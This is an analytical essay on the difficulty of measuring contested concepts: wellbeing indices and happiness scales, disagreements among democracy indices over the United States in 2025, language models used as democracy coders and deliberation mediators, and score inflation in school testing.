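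Since wellbeing has no clear exemplar, a more practical test is to give each side its own word and see whether the argument stops. Suppose one parent thinks their daughter's wellbeing requires free weekends, and the other thinks it requires four hours of violin practice a day. If they agree to talk about "cheerfulness" and "accomplishment" instead, they can measure each without quarreling. This helps, but they still have to decide what she does on Saturday. The critic is right that two concepts were involved, but once they are separated, the parents disagree about how much each one matters.

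### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, while desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

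Imagine a linguist called Ines who spends forty years compiling the first dictionary of a dying language. She sleeps badly, worries constantly and enjoys few of her days. She loses touch with her friends and neglects her health. At 70 she publishes the dictionary, which she has wanted to do more than anything since her twenties, and says she would do it all again. Her life goes badly according to hedonism and very well according to the desire theory. On the objective list she does well on knowledge and achievement and badly on friendship and health, so her score depends on how much each item counts.

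Each account has a familiar weakness. Hedonism gives the same score to a man whose wife loves him and one whose wife secretly despises him, if both feel equally content. The desire theory handles that case better, since the second man wants to be loved and isn't, but it also counts desires based on mistakes or instilled by someone else. An objective list avoids both problems, but somebody has to write the list, and Ines might reject it.

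Measuring wellbeing over a whole life also requires deciding whether the order of good and bad periods matters. Suppose two people experience the same total pleasure, but one has a miserable youth and a happy old age, and the other the reverse. Many people would prefer the first life, but even a perfect record of every moment in both would not determine whether it has more wellbeing.

Which account of wellbeing one chooses can change policy. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* cites a 2010 article in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing. Researchers have since disputed the finding about emotional wellbeing. If it were right, whether economic growth promotes wellbeing would depend on which kind of wellbeing one measures.

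### Mixed claims

Whether the claim "long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing" is true depends on what counts as wellbeing. Alexandrova calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim about a cause or correlation that uses at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgment.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could keep such value judgments out of their work. On Alexandrova's reading, they would do so by adding an "if", as in "If wellbeing is a favorable balance of positive over negative emotions, long commutes lower it." A researcher can test that sentence without accepting its definition of wellbeing. Alexandrova objects that researchers still have to choose which definitions to test, because they can't test them all. They also make value judgments throughout a study, such as which kinds of parental involvement are healthy for a child. Leaving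 all these judgments to philosophers or voters would waste what scientists have learned. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's wellbeing because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends Nagel. Peters argues that researchers could choose a definition because nobody has tested it yet, or report how many people in a community accept it. If psychologists know something about what is good for children, the philosophers and voters who choose the definition ought to listen to them. Peters is right that a finding conditional on a definition can be true whatever one values. But a government deciding whether to spend billions on shortening commutes has to settle on a definition, so someone still has to make the value judgment.

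Alexandrova worries most about researchers who impose a view of wellbeing that the people they study have good reason to reject, or who don't notice that they hold a view at all. A British Treasury economist, for example, told a civil servant Alexandrova knew, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" To prevent both problems, she proposes that researchers state the values behind their measures and check whether their findings hold on all the main accounts of wellbeing. If they don't, a group that includes scholars, researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of the people affected should debate which measure to use.

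A claim that has passed through this process is objective in a procedural sense. It still depends on values, but people can trust it because those values are in the open and have survived criticism. Alexandrova's example is the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national wellbeing should include. The office settled the experts' disagreements by including as many items as was practical, from life satisfaction to life expectancy. That is a fair way to choose the items, but it doesn't determine how much each one should count.

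### Loosely bounded concepts

*A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) explains why a sharper definition often doesn't help. It distinguishes "pinpoint" concepts such as age, which refer to one definite feature, from Ballung concepts. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath took the word from the German for a congested urban area with no clear edge. Health, poverty and quality of life are Ballung concepts. They cover many features, often without a common core, and which features matter depends on the purpose.

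Bradburn and colleagues describe three ways to measure such a concept. Researchers can measure one precise feature of it, which loses much of the meaning. They can report a table of indicators, which keeps more of the meaning but often gives no overall ranking. Or they can combine the indicators into one number, which ranks everything but in effect replaces the original concept with a new one. Bradburn and colleagues think that if several European countries each do well on some health indicators and badly on others, there is no fact about which population is healthiest.

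Combining indicators carelessly can give absurd results. The Hamilton scale, which doctors use to rate depression, gives up to 4 points for suicidal behavior, up to 6 for insomnia and up to 4 for fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide can therefore score the same on these three items as one who fidgets and sleeps a little badly. A drug that only made people drowsy could appear to treat depression because it lowered their insomnia score.

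### Index weights

Few people would defend those points, but often several sets of weights are reasonable. Suppose an index of national wellbeing covers health and freedom, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Country A scores 0.90 on health and 0.50 on freedom, while country B scores 0.60 and 0.75. If *w* is the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on freedom, A ranks first when

0.90*w* + 0.50(1 − *w*) > 0.60*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*).

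This simplifies to 0.55*w* > 0.25, so A comes first only if health's weight is more than about 0.45.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on where the makers of the index start each scale. Suppose the least free country scores 0.40, and the makers rescale the freedom scores so that 0.40 becomes zero. A's freedom score becomes 0.17 and B's becomes 0.58, and B overtakes A although nothing has changed in either country. The makers could also multiply the two scores instead of averaging them, which penalizes a country for doing badly on either one.

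| Method | Country A | Country B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.675 | A |
| Average with 0.4 on health | 0.66 | 0.69 | B |
| Equal weights, with freedom counted from the least free country | 0.53 | 0.59 | B |
| The two scores multiplied | 0.45 | 0.45 | tie |

More data on health and freedom would make the four scores more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these rows to use. Researchers could ask citizens for their own weights, but suppose people in A put 0.6 on health and people in B put 0.3. Each country would then rank first by its own citizens' weights, and the survey can't show whose weights to use for both.

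Another approach uses happiness data to set the weights. If better health raises people's life satisfaction twice as much as greater freedom does, health gets twice the weight. This assumes that life satisfaction is the right account of wellbeing and that equal gaps between survey scores represent equal differences in satisfaction.

### Stretching the happiness scale

Many surveys ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2016) prove in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that, without further assumptions, such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. This holds even if everyone answers honestly and uses the words in the same way.

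| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. To calculate averages, Bond and Lang place the border between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" at 0 and the next border at 1, and assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. The curves that fit the answers have an average of 0.50 in group A and 0.60 in group B. But B's curve is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.68 compared with 0.59 for A. On these curves, the unhappiest 13 percent or so of B are less happy than the unhappiest 13 percent of A.

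The survey shows only the order of people's happiness, so any stretching of the scale that keeps the order fits the answers equally well. Bond and Lang replace each value *x* with −e^(−*cx*), which stretches the bottom of the scale more than the top. If *c* is large enough, the unhappiest people in group B pull its average below A's. In this example *c* has to exceed about 1.75, which makes each step down the scale nearly six times as large as the step above it. A stretch that reverses the ranking exists whenever the two groups' bell curves have different spreads, because such curves always cross.

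Bond and Lang could reverse almost every well-known result they tried, including the finding that having children makes people less happy. They show that the conclusion that Moving to Opportunity, the housing voucher experiment, made people happier also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of happiness. They don't doubt that the experiment reduced symptoms of depression, and they suggest that researchers might do better to study such outcomes directly.

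Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* that results reverse only if people use the scale very unevenly, while the evidence suggests that they treat the steps as roughly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested this experimentally in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* and found that most people depart only slightly from equal steps. They then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates, and found that a plausible amount of stretching of the scale could reverse the direction of about 25 percent of the results. Allowing any amount of stretching raised this to about 60 percent. But about 95 percent of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1 percent level stayed significant at the 5 percent level under any stretching.

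This answers much of Bond and Lang's challenge, since a well-established finding that unemployment makes people unhappy is unlikely to be an artifact of the scale. But it doesn't justify taking weights from happiness data. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the size of one effect relative to another, such as unemployment compared with income, can change substantially even with plausible stretching of the scale, and a weight is a ratio of this kind.

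Other researchers propose comparing medians, because stretching a scale never changes which of two medians is higher. Three broad answers don't show exactly where the median lies, but response times can help, since people tend to answer faster when they are far from the border between two categories. However, the median would stay the same if the unhappiest tenth of the population became far more miserable, and many people think a government should worry about that group most.

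That objection is about values, and it would remain even if researchers knew exactly how people use the scale. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the scale can also represent a rule for adding up different people's wellbeing. Someone who stretches the bottom of the scale may be making a factual claim that misery is further from contentment than it looks, or a moral claim that relieving misery should take priority.

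### Publishing many rankings, or only the safe ones

The makers of an index can publish the results under many weights and let readers choose. They should all do this, because it is honest and takes little work, but the results are easy to misread. For example, A ranks above B for about 55 percent of the possible weights on health, but this doesn't mean A is 55 percent likely to be the better country. That conclusion would require assuming that every weight from 0 to 1 is equally reasonable, including those that ignore freedom.

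A more cautious approach is to rank two countries only when every reasonable weight gives the same answer. A country that scored 0.95 on health and 0.80 on freedom would beat both A and B whatever the weights. If people agreed that health's weight should lie between 0.5 and 0.7, A would beat B even if they couldn't agree on an exact weight.

The longer the list of indicators, the less likely they are to all agree. If each of two countries is equally likely to lead on any indicator, and the indicators are unrelated, the chance that one country leads on all of them is 50 percent with two indicators, about 6 percent with five and 0.2 percent with ten. Real indicators tend to rise and fall together, so the true chances are higher. But the US government's Healthy People 2020 program had 26 leading indicators, and a government that acted only when all of them agreed would seldom act.

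### The Habermas Machine

When the weights matter and people disagree about them, Alexandrova proposes public deliberation, which she admits is expensive and may not succeed. Language models could make it much cheaper. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a mediator built by Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

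Participants first write their opinions on a question. One language model then drafts statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). Participants criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it. In tests with 5,734 people in the UK, more than 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and participants found them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterward (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026). The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more than their share.

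A preference of 56 percent is a modest lead, but even a machine that only matched human mediators could run thousands of groups at once. A bigger concern is that it optimizes predicted endorsement as a proxy for agreement, and people who disagree can endorse the same vague statement. Nearly everyone would accept that "health and freedom both matter greatly", but that doesn't settle whether health's weight is above 0.45. A useful test would require the final statement to name a range of weights, then ask the participants separately whether they accept it.

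Some critics reject the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Many people may also not want AI to facilitate deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part if it did, especially if they already distrusted AI, though they hadn't seen what the AI could produce.

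Newer systems try to avoid relying on a single statement or on constant human effort. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a method by Fish and colleagues that selects a set of statements to represent the range of opinions proportionally, which suits questions on which people may never agree. *Habermolt* itself gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, because people have little time to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Such a representative would have to reflect its owner's views accurately, but the small models that Wang tested on European survey questions could barely predict an individual's answers from basic facts about that person.

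### Whether agreement measures the good or decides what it is

Suppose a citizens' assembly with an excellent AI mediator agrees to give health a weight of 0.5, which puts country A first. Gallie distinguishes between discovering a meaning everyone can accept and proposing one that people then agree to follow. If the assembly had discovered the right weight, other assemblies with different members and mediators should arrive at roughly the same one. If their answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, holding a thousand more assemblies would make the average more precise but give no reason to think it was correct. Even close agreement might only show that people in one culture think alike.

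Part of an assembly's work resembles measurement. Someone who has never been seriously ill may badly misjudge what it is like, and can learn from a member who has. Correcting such mistakes makes the final weight better informed. Once the members agree on the facts, though, anything left to settle is a decision rather than a measurement. The decision can be fair, and Alexandrova argues, without assuming that wellbeing is whatever people say it is, that people have reason to trust a measure chosen this way. Some philosophers still believe there is a correct weight. If they are right, the assembly could be mistaken, but even a complete record of the past and present would not reveal the mistake, so this part of the difficulty is built in.

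Some of the people with the most at stake in long-run wellbeing can't take part in the assembly. A child who is four today will be sixty in 2082 and may by then weigh health and freedom differently than the assembly did, partly because of policies its index encouraged.

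## The health of institutions and the disagreement among democracy indices

Democracy is one of Gallie's examples of an essentially contested concept, yet several organizations publish scores for it every year. Much of what they score is the health of institutions such as courts, legislatures, election offices and newspapers. A healthy institution does its job even under pressure from powerful people, which is hard to observe when there is no such pressure. If a court has never ruled against a president, its judges may be afraid to, or they may never have had grounds to.

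Scores for the United States fell on three well-known democracy indices in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to office, but by very different amounts. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Freedom House is an American nonprofit that rates political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) is part of The Economist Group and sells forecasts to businesses and governments. The scores below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*.

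| Index | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale | Largest earlier one-year fall since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | 0.08 |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3% | 3 |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | 0.07 |

A percentage point on one of these scales may not mean the same as a point on another, so it helps to compare each index with its own past. EIU's fall of 0.20 is nearly three times its largest earlier fall, and V-Dem's is more than twice its own. Both therefore recorded an exceptional year, although their raw figures are the furthest apart. Freedom House, by contrast, had already taken 3 points off the American score in both 2017 and 2020.

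### What the indices count and how they add it up

V-Dem's liberal index covers elections, checks on the executive, the rule of law and individual liberties. According to V-Dem, the largest American falls were on items such as whether the legislature investigates wrongdoing by the executive, how hard the government tries to censor the media, and academic freedom. The American score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which concentrates on elections and the freedoms they depend on, fell from 0.84 to 0.74. V-Dem therefore measured a fall of 0.18 under its liberal definition of democracy and 0.10 under its electoral definition in the same year.

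Neither figure includes any change in how the country runs its elections, because V-Dem rates items such as election fraud only in election years and its 2025 scores reuse the ratings of the 2024 elections. Staffan Lindberg, who directs the V-Dem Institute, warned in V-Dem (2026) that the American score would fall further if the election items also declined in the 2026 midterms. V-Dem will first count the ratings of those elections in its scores for 2026.

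EIU counts several things that have little to do with checks on a president. According to Surf Wiki, it asks 60 questions in five categories, two of which are political participation and political culture. The American scores in EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) were 9.17 for elections, 6.43 for the functioning of government, 8.89 for participation, 6.25 for culture and 8.53 for civil liberties, which average 7.85. A president who alarms people can push participation up while weakening the courts. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) suggests that something similar happened in Canada, where Trump's aggressive stance toward the country may have helped unite Canadians. Turnout in their 2025 election was the highest since 1993, and Canada's score rose by 0.40.

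EIU's questions also allow only two or three answers, worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose its experts lowered two of the 14 answers on the functioning of government and one of the 17 on civil liberties by half a point each. The first category would fall by 0.71 and the second by 0.29. The overall score, which is the average of five categories, would fall by 0.20, the same amount EIU reported. A problem that already scores 0.5 can also get much worse before the experts have to change the answer to 0.

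Freedom House gives countries up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The United States received 32 and 49 in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Outside analysts draft the ratings, advisers vet them, and the final score is a consensus that includes Freedom House's staff, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). V-Dem's experts, typically five or more for each item, answer separately, and a statistical model combines their ratings. A consensus score may change more slowly, since anyone who wants to change it has to persuade the others.

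The way an index combines its component scores also affects the result. V-Dem's electoral index is partly an average of its components and partly their product. If a country scores 0.9 on free elections and 0.8 on free expression, the average is 0.85 and the product is 0.72. If both scores drop by 0.1, the average falls by 0.1, but the product falls by 0.16. Multiplication suits the idea that each part of democracy is worth less without the others, since a vote means less if nobody may criticize the government.

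Some of the disagreement is about facts. EIU credits American courts with limiting the damage to democracy in 2025, while Pew reports that V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints on the executive fell to its lowest level in over a century. Both could be right if judges kept ruling against the administration but had less effect on what it did. Otherwise, at least one set of experts has misjudged the courts.

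Like V-Dem, the Century Foundation recorded a large fall for the United States. Its *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) gives the country 57 points out of 100, down from 79 in its *United States Democracy Meter 2024 Scoring* (2026). State institutions account for 12 of the 22 lost points, including 6 for the executive, whose score fell from 9 out of 10 to 3.

V-Dem estimates a 68 percent chance that the true 2025 value of its liberal democracy index lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Doubling the width of that range gives a rough 95 percent range of 0.46 to 0.68, which is still below the 2024 score of 0.75. These ranges account for disagreement among the experts, but not for mistakes they all share.

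### Whether experts have become too gloomy

Reports on the state of democracy worldwide can give very different impressions from similar figures. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) counts 54 countries that got worse and 35 that got better. EIU thinks that the long democratic recession may be ending, and stresses that almost 75 percent of countries improved or stayed the same. The equivalent Freedom House figure is 72 percent, since 54 of its 195 countries declined.

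The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suspect that gloom has also affected the scores. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter or more lenient than others, but assumes that an expert's strictness doesn't change over time. If years of alarming news made all the experts stricter at once, scores would fall even if democracy had not changed. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for a decline without relying on such judgments by collecting facts that any well-informed person should record the same way.

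The most important of these is whether incumbents lose elections. The share of elections the ruling party loses rose until about 2000 and has shown no clear trend since. Winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their final permitted term 234 times. They tried to evade the limit in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, again with no clear trend. The evidence on the press is mixed, because the number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000 while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

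One objection is that modern leaders undermine democracy too subtly for such counts to show it. Little and Meng reply that leaders take over the media and the election authorities mainly to stay in power, so if they were getting better at it, they should be losing less often. This argument is strong, but Little and Meng acknowledge that leaders may have governed worse than before and used unfair methods to offset the votes they lost as a result, which would leave their rate of defeat unchanged.

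Little and Meng don't deny that democracy has declined in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela. Their data stop around 2020 and describe world averages, so they can't show what happened to democracy in the United States in 2025. Judged by whether incumbents lose elections, American democracy looked healthy throughout that year, because the president's party had lost the White House in 2024.

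### V-Dem's reply

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, including Lindberg, replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), which argues that supposedly objective data also contain judgments. Little and Meng took much of their election data from a project whose coders record facts such as whether opposition parties could run. When two of its coders checked the same cases, they agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent of the time on one item.

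Agreement between coders doesn't make a measure valid either. Coders could all agree on whether a country's name includes "democratic", but North Korea's does. Little and Meng combined 12 of their indicators into an index. China scored a perfect 1.00 on it from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The index had only four indicators for China, all easy to satisfy, and one was whether the constitution limited the leader's term. When China abolished that limit in 2018, its score fell to 0.75. Turkey scored highest on the index in 1980, the year its army staged a coup.

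Little and Meng warned against using their index to judge single countries. Its errors might cancel out in a world average. Missing data are a more serious problem because the errors they cause may not cancel out. Knutsen and colleagues found that countries whose democracy was declining were more likely to lack data, so the average tends to leave out the countries where a decline would show. But they identified those countries using V-Dem's index, whose accuracy is itself in dispute.

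They also looked for signs of growing pessimism among V-Dem's experts, who may revise their old ratings when they add new ones. An expert who had become stricter might be expected to lower some old ratings. Between the 2019 and 2023 versions of the data, less than 1.4 percent of experts changed their ratings on any given item, and those who did weren't consistently more negative. Scores also didn't fall everywhere. From 2012 to 2022, the electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. Ratings of free expression fell far more often than ratings of elections.

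These results are evidence against the idea that pessimism among experts lowers every score equally. They are weaker evidence against pessimism that affects only countries already in the news, where experts may interpret each new event as part of a familiar story.

### The question about restaurants

Several of the same researchers then ran an experiment on V-Dem's experts, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 they surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries that year. They asked roughly half about democracy worldwide before asking about trends in the expert's own country, and reversed the order for the rest. If thinking about global decline makes experts more pessimistic about their own country, the first group should rate its trends lower. The researchers also asked whether local restaurants had improved,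 since world politics should not affect that.

| Ten-year trend in the expert's country (0 = much worse, 1 = much better) | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect was statistically significant for restaurants but not for democracy. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep world trends from influencing their judgments about their own subject, even if their mood influences their judgments about other topics.

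That conclusion is too confident. The interval for democracy includes a drop of 0.11, which is larger than the estimated effect on restaurants, and the two effects are too close together for the experiment to show that they differ. The treatment was also weak, because 88 percent of these experts already believed that democracy had declined worldwide, and one question could do little more than remind them of it. The experiment also could not test the effect of ten years of worrying headlines, which cannot be randomly assigned.

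The researchers who ran the test have a stake in the result, since they work with V-Dem data and published the paper in V-Dem's series. But they registered their main analyses in advance and thank Little and Meng for comments on the design.

Their analysis of real ratings is more reassuring. They estimated that if the experts had been as optimistic about world trends as they were pessimistic, the typical change in a rating since 2012 would have been a rise of 0.04 instead of a fall of 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change. This estimate rests on a correlation, so the effect of pessimism may be even smaller. A bias of that size is far too small to explain a fall of 0.18 in one year. But the average world score has fallen only slightly since its peak, so even a small shared bias could account for a good part of the global decline.

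None of this evidence covers the people who rated the United States for 2025. They might share a political outlook that colored their view of the new administration, which the 2024 survey could not have detected. Ordinary citizens would be no more neutral. Pew found that the share of Republicans who call American democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17 to 38 percent between April 2024 and March 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 22 to 12 percent.

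### Language models as coders

A language model might seem a useful check on the experts, because it has no career in political science and bad news doesn't affect its mood. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) gave two models the questions that V-Dem's experts answer, covering 54 items in 171 countries for 2023. The models received no documents, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. V-Dem published its 2023 ratings after both models' training data ended, so the models could not simply have memorized the answers.

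The average correlation with the experts' ratings within each country was 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.50 for Meta's Llama 3.1. But GPT-4o rated about 80 percent of countries lower than the experts did, and Llama rated 97 percent of them higher. On scales that mostly run from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.28 points below the experts' and Llama's were 0.5 points above. The gaps were small for countries on which the experts agree, such as Denmark. They were widest for countries on which the experts disagree, such as Libya, and those are the countries for which a second opinion would be most useful.

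Averaging the two models' scores brought them within about 0.1 points of the experts' scores, because one model's scores were higher than the experts' and the other's were lower. Repeating this requires knowing in advance the direction in which each model differs from the experts. Weidmann and colleagues could learn this only by comparing the models with the experts, and a model chosen for its agreement with the experts can't show whether the experts are biased.

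Newer models haven't solved the problem. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested three of them on 53 of the same items. JEV, a model from TypeSafe that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, produced ratings that had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and 0.59 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is free to download. These models may have seen V-Dem's ratings in training, which would inflate the correlations.

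| Model | Exact match with the experts, all ratings | Exact match, ratings that had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 35% |

The last column matters most, because people consult an index mainly to find out whether something has changed. Only 877 of the 9,041 ratings differed from the year before. Copying the 2022 ratings would have matched the experts on the other 90 percent, far more than any of the models did, but would have missed every coup, crackdown and reform. A set of ratings can therefore match the experts' closely overall and still miss almost every change.

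AI coders would also be worth having if they could notice change. They are cheap enough to rate a country every week instead of once a year, which could supply the long records needed to detect warning signs of collapse. But if a model's information about a country comes mostly from older text, its weekly ratings would stay steady while the courts lost their independence. Luna was also overconfident, giving its chosen answer an average probability of 91 percent but matching the experts 52 percent of the time.

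This was a hard test, however, because the researchers gave the models only a country, a year and a question, and turned off Luna's and Qwen's ability to reason before answering. A stronger model given the year's court rulings, laws and local newspapers would probably detect much more. But its sources would also include the coverage that Little and Meng think misled the human experts, and in a censored country they would be limited to what the government allowed people to publish.

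### Error, concealment and dispute

Researchers can do more about error than about the other parts of the disagreement. Using more experts would reduce the effect of chance differences between them, and offering more answer options would let EIU record smaller changes. A shared drift in standards needs a different remedy. V-Dem now asks newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900 as well as recent years, so that they judge the present against a longer past. Researchers could also ask experts to rate the same written description of an imaginary country every year. If its score kept falling, the experts' standards must have risen, since the description stayed the same.

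Concealment is harder to deal with because governments respond to whatever researchers measure. Suppose a newspaper owner drops a story about a minister after an official mentions the paper's unpaid taxes. Nobody goes to jail, so the pressure doesn't show up in a count of imprisoned journalists. Fewer journalists may be murdered because a government has become less repressive, or because reporters have stopped writing the stories that used to get them killed. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud that looks for unnatural patterns in the digits of reported vote counts. Once researchers had described the test publicly, officials could defeat it by making up more random-looking numbers.

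Local experts may hear about the call to the newspaper owner, so it is worth continuing to ask them. Concealment is a practical difficulty, since an observer who knew every fact would know about the call. But better tools for detecting pressure give governments a reason to find quieter ways of applying it.

Neither remedy would settle what democracy is. Some of Trump's supporters think a president makes government more democratic by taking control of federal agencies, because voters chose the president and not the officials. V-Dem counts weaker checks on the president as a loss of liberal democracy. The two sides could agree about every dismissal and every court order and still disagree about the score. Researchers who define democracy by competitive elections alone would want to wait for the next election before lowering the score at all.

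V-Dem handles this dispute sensibly by publishing five indices for different conceptions of democracy. Readers can see that America's score fell almost twice as much on the liberal index as on the electoral one. But having five indices doesn't help an aid agency that has to choose a single number as a condition for its grants. If the agency chose an electoral index, a government could take over the courts and still keep its funding by counting votes honestly.

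## Understanding and the inflation of test scores

A school whose rating depends on a test is in much the same position as a government whose grants depend on its elections. The test covers only part of what the school should teach, and the school can neglect the rest without lowering its rating. Someone who understands fractions can explain them, use them on an unfamiliar problem and notice when an answer is far too big. Examiners don't have time to check this for a whole year of mathematics, so they ask a few dozen questions and generalize from the answers.

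### A test as a small sample

In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who chooses interns partly by their vocabulary. The applicants know far too many words to test them all, so the publisher picks 40, such as "feckless", that some applicants will know and others won't. Someone who knows 30 of them probably has a larger vocabulary than someone who knows 20. Suppose a stranger then stops every applicant on the way in and teaches them the 40 words. Most will score highly whatever their vocabulary, and those who listened will beat applicants who know more words but didn't listen. The publisher chose good words and the applicants did learn them, but the publisher can no longer use the scores to estimate how many other words each applicant knows.

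Score inflation is a gain on a test that does not carry over to other measures of the same knowledge. A simple model shows when it happens. Suppose a test covers a share *t* of the topics in a subject. If students' mastery of the tested topics rises by *a* and their mastery of the untested ones by *b*, their score rises by *a*, but their mastery of the whole subject rises by only *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*. Subtracting the second from the first gives

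inflation = (1 − *t*)(*a* − *b*).

Suppose the test covers a fifth of the topics, and students have mastered half of both the tested and the untested material. Their teacher moves lesson time to the tested topics, so mastery of those rises to 80 percent and mastery of the rest falls to 45 percent. The score rises by 30 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises only from 50 to 52 percent, so 28 of the 30 points are inflation. If mastery of the untested topics had fallen to 40 percent, the students would know less than before, and their scores would still have risen by 30 points. Unless the test covers everything, inflation is zero only when *a* equals *b*, that is, when mastery of the untested topics improves as much as mastery of the tested ones.

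### How scores become inflated

Koretz uses the term "reallocation" for the teacher's shift of lesson time. Some reallocation is desirable. If a test shows that ninth graders can't solve basic equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. Scores become inflated when the extra time comes from other material that matters.

Teachers can often guess which material to drop, because tests are similar from year to year. Koretz's *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability* shows a chart made by the mathematics department of a high school in Quincy, Massachusetts, that matched textbook sections with past test questions. Only two of the seven sections in one algebra chapter had any matching questions.

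Coaching means teaching students to exploit details of the test. Koretz quotes a review-sheet question about how much each member of a band must raise if the total is $12,000. The question on the real exam was how much each cheerleader must pay if the total is $420. In a commercial guide to the Massachusetts test, students read that right triangles often have sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13, which is less useful for measuring a roof than for passing the test. The interns who learned the 40 words at least knew those words, whereas a student who gets an equation right by eliminating the wrong choices may not be able to solve it.

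A school can also raise its average without changing what anyone knows, by exempting weak students from the test or holding them back a year. Staff can cheat as well. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt used suspicious answer patterns and other signs to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

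### Giving students a different test

The direct way to look for inflation is to give the same students another test of the same subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban school district that published its schools' scores. When the district replaced its commercial test after 1986, third graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, but they had recovered by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in randomly chosen classrooms. The typical school scored about four months lower in mathematics than it had on the same test in 1986. The recovery on the new test therefore didn't mean students had become better at mathematics in general.

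About 750 students had scores on both tests. The table shows where the typical student ranked in the country, as a percentile.

| Subject | District's current test | Old test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 51 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 |

Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so the researchers gave another group a different version of the current test, which also didn't count. Those students scored within two percentile points of their official results. Low effort therefore probably explains little of the gap, although recent practice on the official test may have hidden some of the effect. A third group took a new test with the same content but different kinds of questions, which the researchers had adjusted for difficulty using students in other districts. This group scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading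 than on the official test.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* rejects the idea that high stakes cause inflation, and criticizes this much-cited evidence for coming from one unnamed district and unnamed tests. That criticism was fair in 1991, but researchers have since found similar gaps in places that anyone can check.

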